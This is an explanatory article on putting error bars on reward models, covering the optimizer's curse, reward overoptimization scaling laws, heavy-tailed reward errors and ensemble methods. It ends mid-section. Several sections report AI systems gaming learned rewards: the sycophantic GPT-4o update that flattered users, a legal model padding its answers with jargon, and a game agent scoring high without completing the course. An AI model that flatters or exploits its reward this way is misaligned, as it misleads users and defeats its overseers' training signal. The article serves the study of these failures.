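# Estimating the uncertainty of learned representations in AI models of human values

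## What a learned representation of values is and what its uncertainty means

A learned representation of human values is an approximation of what people want that a neural network learns from examples of human judgement, because nobody can write the rules down in full. The most widely used kind is the reward model, a network that takes in a piece of text and outputs a single number estimating how good people would find it. Companies use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit the reward model to human judgements, then train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce high-scoring replies more often and low-scoring replies less often.

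A reward model's score normally comes without a margin of error, so a score of 1.2 looks the same whether thousands of people judged similar text or nobody did. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to supply this margin. With values, it is unclear which quantity the margin should apply to, a problem that rarely arises in forecasting temperature. The score is one candidate, but a method that works for it may give no information about the other quantities that underlie it.

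### From a reply to a score

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend has asked what he thought of her novel, and he doesn't know what to say because he disliked it. Reply A suggests that he praise the dialogue and be frank about the slow middle chapters. Reply B suggests that he call the book wonderful. Developers train a reward model on many pairs like this one. According to the talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*, they collect many prompts, collect two answers to each, and ask a person or a crowd which answer they prefer.

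The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra part on top. The language model turns the prompt and the reply into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which the rest of the network uses for its predictions. This list is the learned representation in the strict sense, and most researchers call it the embedding. The extra part, known as the head, turns the list into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich of ways to put error bars on reward models, includes the simplest kind of head:

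r = θᵀz

Here z is the embedding and θ is a list of learned weights. We multiply each number in the embedding by its weight and add up the results.

For example, an embedding might have three numbers that track candour, flattery and length, though the numbers in a real embedding seldom match named qualities so neatly. If reply A has the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), reply B has (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), and the weights are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, then reply A scores 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2 and reply B scores 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.4.

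To connect scores with choices, most of this work relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and the gap of 0.8 between our two replies gives 0.69.

The labeller, the person who compares the replies, chooses A. Training uses a loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fitted, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The loss here is 0.37, and it would have been 1.17 if she had chosen B. One step of training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which for this head means adding a multiple of the difference between the two embeddings, (0.6, −0.4, 0). With a step size of 1, the multiple is 0.31, the probability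 the model gave to the rejected reply. The weights become roughly 1.19, −0.62 and 0.8, the gap grows to 0.96, and the predicted probability rises to 0.72. Candour now counts more in a reply's favour, and flattery counts more against it. The weight on length is unchanged because the two replies were equally long, so the comparison gave no evidence about length.

If this were the only comparison, training would widen the gap indefinitely, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. In practice, a penalty on large weights or other labellers who choose B will limit the gap. If a hundred people judged the pair and 69 chose A, the best-fitting gap would be log(69/31), or about 0.80.

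The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. A single score and its error bar therefore mean little until something fixes the zero point. *RewardUQ* treats this as a practical problem, because copies of a model that give the same prediction for every comparison can still show a large spread in their scores merely because the scores are offset by different constants.

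The 0.69 is not enough as an uncertainty estimate, though some of the work that *RewardUQ* reviews uses the gap between two scores in this way. The formula returns a probability for any two texts, including two strings of gibberish. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the same problem in a network that reads handwritten zip codes. The network has to divide its probability among the ten digits even when the page shows a squashed bug, because it has no output for "none of the above". A model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out as predicted. Rudner and Toner add that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may lose its calibration on data that differ from its training data, with no guarantee of a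 warning.

An error bar on a score gives information that the 0.69 doesn't. Suppose each score in the example is accurate to within 0.5. Then the gap could be anything from −0.2 to 1.8, and the probability that people prefer A could be anything from 0.45 to 0.86. The prediction is still 0.69, but at the low end of that range people slightly prefer the flattering lie.

### Four things to be uncertain about

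The margin of 0.5 is uncertainty about the score. In the toy model it comes from the weights, because other weights would have fitted the same comparisons about as well, and some would score reply A quite differently. The uncertainty would be especially clear for a very long reply, since its score would depend mainly on the weight for length, which no comparison has tested.

The embedding is also uncertain. A calculation that puts error bars only on the weights treats the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) as exact, but a different language model, or the same one trained on different text, would have produced different numbers for the same reply. This matters most when the embedding blurs a distinction that people care about. If a tactful truth and a tactful lie have almost the same embedding, no choice of weights can separate them. Their scores and error bars will be nearly identical, and the error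 bars may well be narrow.

Some researchers study how a network represents a single concept instead of studying its final score. They look for a latent feature, a direction or pattern in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to an idea such as "this claim is true" or "this outcome is good". They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the idea from those numbers. The uncertainty is about whether the probe has found the right direction, and over what range of inputs that direction still corresponds to the idea. This range is called the feature's domain of validity.

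Finally, the feedback records that the labeller chose reply A, but not why. She may value honesty, she may have found A kinder or more practical, or her employer's instructions may have told her to mark down lies. Each explanation fits her choice, but they would lead to different scores for some future replies.

### Ignorance, noise and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time

Statisticians also sort uncertainty by whether more data would help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little evidence, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. For example, a few comparisons between long and short replies would settle the untested weight on length. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the data, and more data would not remove it. If people split 69 to 31 over the two replies about the novel, asking another thousand people would measure the split more precisely but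 would not narrow it.

A standard way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, several models that differ in their random choices, and measure how much they disagree. This can miss uncertainty about the outcome itself, as an example from Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who writes about value learning, shows. If a dozen networks are trained to bet on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, they will all bet on heads, since it is the better bet. Because they agree, the estimated uncertainty is zero, even though the result of the toss is almost as uncertain as that of a fair coin. To capture that uncertainty, one has to train the networks to output the probability of heads, which mostly restricts one to training objectives that reward accurate prediction.

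With probabilities in hand the two kinds can be pulled apart. *RewardUQ* gives the usual decomposition, which in words reads:

total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average of the variance that each model predicts

The first term on the right is the epistemic uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and every network outputs 0.51, the first term is zero and the second is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. If two networks trained on too few tosses instead output 0.11 and 0.91, their average is still 0.51 and the total variance is still about 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. A few hundred more tosses would greatly improve the forecasts of these two networks but not those of networks that already agree, and the averaged forecast alone doesn't show which case applies.

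For reward models, where the noise belongs depends on what one assumes about people. The Bradley-Terry model assumes one fixed scoring function and puts all the randomness in people's choices, with the probability of choosing one reply over another set by the difference between their scores. *RewardUQ* concludes that the score itself carries only epistemic uncertainty, which follows from this assumption and is only as sound as it is. For instance, if people split evenly between replies A and B, the model gives the two replies equal scores whether everyone is indifferent or half the public loves A and the other half detests it.

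Other designs let the score vary. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, describes reward models that output a distribution of scores, whose variance serves as a measure of ambiguity in the human data. It also describes Bayesian reward models, which keep a probability distribution over their weights and so capture epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread across an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of an action, and separately measures disagreement between people by the spread across several human ratings of the same action.

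Rudner and Toner warn that on some inputs every member of an ensemble may also give the same incorrect answer, which creates a false impression of confidence. The spread is then zero, as it is for the coin, so the spread alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

### Feedback as communication

Steiner's example comes from *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a survey he published on 5 December 2023. He begins by imagining an AI model of human values that takes in a situation and outputs a goodness rating, and asks what the error bars on that rating are. He lists several uses for them: choosing which examples to ask people about next, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and correcting for the optimiser's curse, the tendency for the highest of many noisy estimates to be an overestimate. His own, more specific motive was to measure where a concept's domain of validity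 ends, because optimisation can push a concept outside that domain when an AI system pursues it from its model of the world.

He reviewed the main families of methods and tentatively ranked ensembles first. He also found the literature less relevant to alignment than he had hoped, mostly because, he wrote, "my expectations were confused". He had wanted a measure of uncertainty about human values, which neither of the standard kinds provided.

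A model learns aleatoric uncertainty from data with known answers. A network can learn how noisy coin tosses are because somebody records each result, but nobody has such a record for human values. A comparison shows what a labeller picked, but not whether it was good. Finding a latent feature that seems to represent human values and computing its variance over a training set does not help either, because that variance describes the training set.

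Epistemic uncertainty comes closer. As the literature uses the term, it measures how reliably a given training procedure leads to the same answer. If researchers train twelve models in the same way and use the same kind of probe to find the direction for "dog" in each, the spread among the twelve directions is a valid statistic. But Steiner objects that it takes the training procedure and the probing method for granted, and for human values these are among the things in doubt. If the researchers had collected ratings instead of comparisons, or trained the probe on other examples, all twelve directions would have been different.

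His alternative is to think of training as communication, in which "we're trying to communicate something to the AI via architecture and data". The system should then be uncertain about how to interpret the message. Suppose labellers compare thousands of pairs like the two replies about the novel and almost always choose the candid one. The noise is low, and a dozen reward models trained on the data agree closely. The feedback could still mean either that people want honest replies or that they want replies that strike the labeller as honest. Both interpretations fit every comparison, because a labeller can only go by how a reply strikes her, so another ten thousand comparisons from the same people would fit both as well. But the interpretations differ on whether people want a reply containing a falsehood that the labeller can't detect.

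For many ambiguities, this seems to be ordinary epistemic uncertainty over a larger set of hypotheses, which can be handled by writing down both readings, giving each a probability, and updating. Better-chosen comparisons can show, for example, whether labellers prefer candour or length. Steiner allows that the standard measures might cover what he is after if someone designed a game that gave an AI system a reason to come up with diverse interpretations of human concepts. For harder ambiguities, somebody has to think of the rival readings first, and then find another type of evidence, such as an expert's check of the facts or the labellers' own account of what they meant. The survey offers no procedure for either step, and Steiner says he does not yet know what he wants from this sort of uncertainty, so his argument is better read as describing a problem than as offering a method.

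*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that the error in a learned reward is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. That assumption fails if all the models in the ensemble share a misreading, because the error can be large even when the models agree with one another and so do the human ratings.

Steiner later added a correction at the top of the survey, dated 27 January (presumably 2024), saying that the post "neglects the entire sub-field of estimating uncertainty of learned representations" and linking to a benchmark for such estimates. The survey touches on latent features but does not cover error bars on the embedding as a whole, the list of numbers that both the scores and the probes use as input. He wrote that he might cover the subject in a separate post, but the list of his posts up to January 2026 does not include one.

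## What goes wrong when the learned score is treated as exact

Leaving error bars off a reward model's scores does limited harm if people only read the scores, but more if they use them to choose between replies, because a reply that the model overrates is more likely to be chosen. In best-of-n sampling, developers generate n replies to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Like reinforcement learning, this favours both good replies and replies that the reward model overrates.

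### The optimizer's curse

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, as Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

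The proof is short, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), another blog post, sets it out. Write μ for true values and v for estimates. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then:

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The choice of m doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero, and so does the right-hand side. The left-hand side, which is the surprise after the choice, therefore averages zero or less. This average is below zero whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option.

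The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original figure for the disappointment was 0.22, which was too low because of a simulation error. At a separation of 3, the chooser picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

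Suppose a reward model scores 100 replies to a prompt. The replies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because value and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. The best-scoring reply therefore has an average true value of about 1.77. A developer who could see the true values would pick a reply with an average value of 2.51.

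If the errors have variance σ² instead of 1, Bayes' rule gives the average true value of a reply with score s:

corrected value = s / (1 + σ²)

This is the mean of the posterior, the probability distribution for the true value once the score is known. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by such posterior means. A developer who does so will on average get what she expects, because the posterior mean is the average true value given the scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that her choices will be at least as good on average as choices based on the raw scores.

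Both results depend on her having the right prior, the distribution of true values she assumes before seeing any scores. If she thought true values had a variance of 4, she would multiply each score by 4/5 instead of 1/2, and would expect 2.84 from a reply worth 1.77. Smith and Winkler partly address this by using the estimates to help set the prior, so that an unusually high score shrinks towards both the average of all the scores and the initial guess.

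### When error bars change the choice

In the example with 100 replies, the correction halves every score without changing their order, so the developer picks the same reply but expects less from it. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the estimate is overoptimistic but the decision may still be good. A single error bar for a whole reward model, calculated from its average accuracy on a test set, can correct the developer's expectations but can't change which reply they pick.

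Error bars change the choice when they differ from one reply to the next. Suppose candidate A scores 3 with an error whose standard deviation is 3, and candidate B scores 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A might be a very long reply of a kind that no labeller has compared, and B an ordinary reply that resembles thousands in the training data. The corrected values are:

A: 3 / (1 + 9) = 0.3

B: 1.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2

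A has twice B's score, but its expected value, 0.3, is a quarter of B's. The correction doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since 0.3 is the average value of replies with A's score and error. Some training methods subtract a further penalty for uncertainty.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated the same idea with boxes of gold coins. The label on each box showed the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box used one-sided dice, so its label of 50 was exact. The other nine used twenty-sided dice, and the highest label among them was 60. All nine contained 45 coins, so a person who chose the box with the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50. A single estimate of the labels' average error would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have applied equally to the exact label and the noisy ones.

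### Goodhart's law and the experiments of 2022

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it in a later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The optimizer's curse is a mild case of it. If the developer in the example generates 10,000 replies instead of 100, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 5.45 and an average value of 2.72. She overestimates its value by more than before but still gets a better reply.

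With real reward models, the true quality can fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied when this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and defined its score, the gold score, as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

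They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original policy:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of reply x under the new policy and Q(x) its probability under the old one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 replies costs about 6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

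best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25 and returns to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps climbing throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

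Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original, did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

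Gao and colleagues derived the same shrinkage formula as above and noted that it can't explain a peak in the gold score, because under independent, normally distributed errors, a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average. They attributed most of the decline to replies unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will give very long answers high scores even after extra length has stopped helping. Error bars on individual scores might reveal this failure, because they should be wide for very long answers, where there is little evidence.

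The experiments leave out another source of error because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas a human labeller may choose a reply that only looks good. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. They also expected that policies in 2022 were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

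### Measurements since then

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. Quality, judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well.

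How much optimisation a given quantity of data can support remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the average improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across replies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is similar to that in the example with 100 replies. The highest of n normal draws averages roughly √(2 log n), and best-of-n sampling produces a KL divergence of about log n, so a larger K allows a wider search. But M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the search extends beyond the replies that the comparisons give information about.

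To test the dependence on M, the researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The peak score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right from that proxy alone, but the square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels contained no noise. Under either formula, the returns to data diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

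Aouad and colleagues used simulated labels and selected from fixed pools of replies, so they haven't shown that the same law holds for human feedback or for a policy in training. They also needed the gold score to locate each peak. Developers have no gold score for human values, and they can't tell from the proxy's score when the peak has passed. They could use the formula to estimate when to stop, but it sets one limit for the whole policy and doesn't identify which replies have misleading scores.

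Errors in the learned score don't always make true reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks replies perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. True reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the replies that optimisation favours.

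Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what will happen. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best replies, where optimisation concentrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, provides some evidence that ordinary tests can mislead. It reports that, on validation tasks, learned judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score consistently beat judges that only give an answer, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers train a policy against them. An error bar calculated from validation data could mislead in the same way, since it measures error on ordinary replies and the policy will soon produce unusual ones.

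### Why a KL penalty can fail

RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, in the hope of keeping the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

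For example, suppose the probability that a reply's error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1. One reply in a million then has an error above 1,000. A new policy could produce such replies once in every 200 attempts and otherwise behave exactly like the original. Its average score would rise by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats. Producing errors above a million five times in a million attempts would give the same gain, with a KL divergence below 0.0001 nats. The same gain is possible with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so no penalty proportional to the KL divergence rules out this strategy. And since nearly all the replies are unchanged, the policy is no more useful than the original.

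By contrast, if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty lets the true value of the best policy grow indefinitely if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed with no upper limit.

Heavy tails also break the rule that a higher score means a higher corrected value. Kwa and colleagues considered keeping only replies that score above some threshold. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of those replies returns to that of ordinary replies as the threshold rises, because an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error. This is one way quality could peak and then decline even if the type of reply stays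 the same. A standard deviation may also be the wrong error bar to report. In the 1/x² example it is infinite, but an estimate from a few thousand ordinary replies would be finite and would greatly understate the risk of large errors.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for such errors. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their samples, although the larger model's scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy.

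These results suggest that heavy tails were not a serious problem for those two models, but both were small, and light-tailed scores don't strictly guarantee light-tailed errors. The theorem shows that a useless high-scoring policy exists, not that training would find it. Developers can also rule out this failure by capping the reward. The independence assumption seems to be the weaker part of the reassuring result, since Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it appears to fail in practice.

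### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

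OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation that a user copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

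The two replies about the friend's novel show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives the candid reply 1.2 and the flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users gives them 0.2 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 1.00 to 0.52. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.76 to 0.60. Only the weights have changed, and both signals might be very precise measures of what they track.

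Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

Error bars on OpenAI's main reward signal might have helped if the new model's replies were more flattering than those OpenAI had used to train that signal. The error bars could then have widened during training and prompted someone to read the replies. It's unclear from OpenAI's account whether the replies were that unusual. Comparing the signals could also have revealed a growing number of replies that users liked but the main signal scored poorly, although both signals could have had narrow error bars even while they disagreed.

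More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. ChatGPT's users give a great deal of feedback, so a model trained on it could predict with little uncertainty that they give flattering replies a thumbs-up. A larger trial would have given a more precise estimate of how many people liked the update. The important uncertainty was whether a thumbs-up means the reply was good for the person who gave it. Before the release, OpenAI's only evidence on that question was the testers' unease.

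### Goblins, and rules that people write by hand

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

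OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit then spread to conversations without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause.

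OpenAI doesn't say whether a learned model produced this reward, but it seems likely because playfulness is hard to score with a fixed rule. If so, the error was a consistent preference that several copies of the reward model trained on the same examples might all have shared. Their agreement would have made the error bars narrow. The audit instead found the problem by checking whether the reward went up when a suspicious feature was present.

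A hand-written rule has no error bars of this sort. Kwa and colleagues mention a well-known racing game in which an AI system earned a high score without completing the course. The game's score was exact, but its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases the source of the error is harder to identify. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and about 86 extra words on average as it was trained on legal questions. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong during training and only 4 went from wrong to right. Either a learned judge that overrates legal style or a hand-written rule that counts citations could cause this pattern. The judge may not have seen enough good and bad legal answers to tell them apart, in which case more examples could help, but someone would have to rewrite the rule.

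## Estimating the uncertainty of a reward model's score

A reward model with error bars outputs two numbers for each reply, a score r and an uncertainty u. *RewardUQ* turns them into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a multiplier chosen by the developer. To get a range for a comparison, it combines the top of one reply's interval with the bottom of the other's. If u is 0.25 for both replies about the friend's novel and β is 2, each score gets the margin of 0.5 assumed in the earlier example.

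Developers can estimate u in several ways, some of which require far more resources than others. Each method assumes something about where the errors in a score come from. If that assumption is false, u can be small even for a reply whose score is badly wrong.

### Full ensembles

The most common approach is to train an ensemble of K reward models on the same comparisons. The models use different random seeds, which can set the initial weights of the head and the order of the training data. Some developers also give each model its own resampled version of the data, in which some comparisons appear twice and others not at all. Every model then scores the reply, and r and u are the mean and standard deviation of the results:

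r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( Σ (rₖ − r)² / (K − 1) )

If five models give reply A scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, then r is 1.2 and u is about 0.25.

Ensembles tend to be small because training five models takes five times as much computation as training one, and all five have to score every reply that the policy produces. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the variance, u². If the members' scores are roughly normal, the typical relative error in the variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and still 32% for twenty. The relative error in u is about half as large, so with five members, two equally uncertain replies can easily get values of u that differ by half.

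Adding members reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't add new sources of disagreement. The method assumes that the random choices cover the ways the score could be wrong. If all the members start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same labellers, they can share any mistake that comes from either.

### Scores that drift apart

Because the training loss ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores, an ensemble can show a large spread even when its members agree about every comparison. Suppose three members have drifted apart like this:

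| Member | Reply A | Reply B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 0.8 |

All three predict that 69% of people prefer A, but the formula gives u = 3 for each reply. With β = 2, the range for that probability runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

*RewardUQ* deals with this by centring the scores, a step that it calls crucial and often overlooked. During training it adds a penalty to each member's loss:

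(γ/n) Σ (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

Here n is the number of comparisons and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a gap of 0.8, the penalty is smallest when the scores are 0.4 and −0.4. If all three members gave those scores, u would be zero, which is correct because they agree about the comparison. A small γ is enough to fix the constant and has little effect on the gaps. *RewardUQ* searched for good settings and found that the best γ for an ensemble of heads was 0.01 for seven of the ten base models and 0 for the other three. For those three, another penalty kept the weights near their starting values, which may have limited the drift.

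The penalty can blur differences between prompts, because it pulls the scores of two excellent replies to one prompt towards zero and does the same to two poor replies to another. Someone who already has an uncentred ensemble can instead calculate the gap for each member, which cancels any constant exactly, and then take the standard deviation of the gaps.

### Cheaper ensembles

Language models use most of an ensemble's computing resources, so a more efficient design runs each reply through a single language model with fixed weights and passes the embedding to many small heads. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a network with two layers of 128 nodes. For an embedding of 4,000 numbers, each head has about half a million weights, so all 20 add roughly 10 million to a model that may have billions.

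Small heads trained on the same embeddings may end up nearly identical. To keep them different, *RewardUQ* can penalise each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads still agree where the comparisons contain strong evidence, because the evidence outweighs the penalty, but they keep their starting values where there is no evidence.

In the toy model, for instance, no comparison tested the weight on length, so three linear heads that start with length weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 will keep them. A reply of length 0.5 then gets an uncertainty of 0.3 from this source, and a reply of length 5 gets an uncertainty of 3. The uncertainty grows for unusually long replies, as it should, but its size depends on how widely the developer chose to spread the starting weights.

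The heads can't disagree about anything that the shared embedding leaves out. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member alter the embedding without training a full copy of the language model. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction:

W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the correction has far fewer weights than W. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights, while a correction of rank 16, the rank that *RewardUQ* uses, has 128,000.

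*RewardUQ* trains eight sets of these corrections, called adapters, each with its own linear head. This saves memory, but a reply still has to pass through the language model eight times because each adapter produces a different embedding. *RewardUQ* applied this method only to models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation this requires. The adapters also start from the same pretrained model, so if that model represents some distinction poorly, all eight may do the same.

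### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero at random, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on so that one trained model can take the place of an ensemble. The network scores the same reply many times, with different numbers set to zero each time, and u is the standard deviation of those scores.

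The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. It trains a policy directly on the comparisons and infers the score of a reply from how much training changed its probability:

r = c × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

With c = 0.1, a reply that has become twice as likely scores about 0.07 higher. The constant term is hard to calculate, but it cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. Dropout is applied just before the output layer, so the policy needs only one pass through its main layers for each text. It then reruns only the output layer for each of 20 random dropout patterns.

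The toy model shows what this method assumes. Candour, flattery and length contribute 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4 to reply A's score. If dropout removes each contribution with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, the variance is:

u² = p / (1 − p) × (0.9² + 0.1² + 0.4²)

With p = 0.01, u is about 0.10, and with p = 0.1 it is about 0.33. Neither figure depends on how much evidence there is for the weights, so a hundred comparisons would give the same u as a million if they led to the same weights. If the weight on length happened to be zero, length would add nothing to u, even though nobody had tested it.

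Dropout in a deep network is harder to analyse because training with it also shapes the weights, and u may still tend to be larger for unfamiliar replies. But developers have to choose the dropout rate, which directly affects the size of the error bars. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

### A Bayesian last layer

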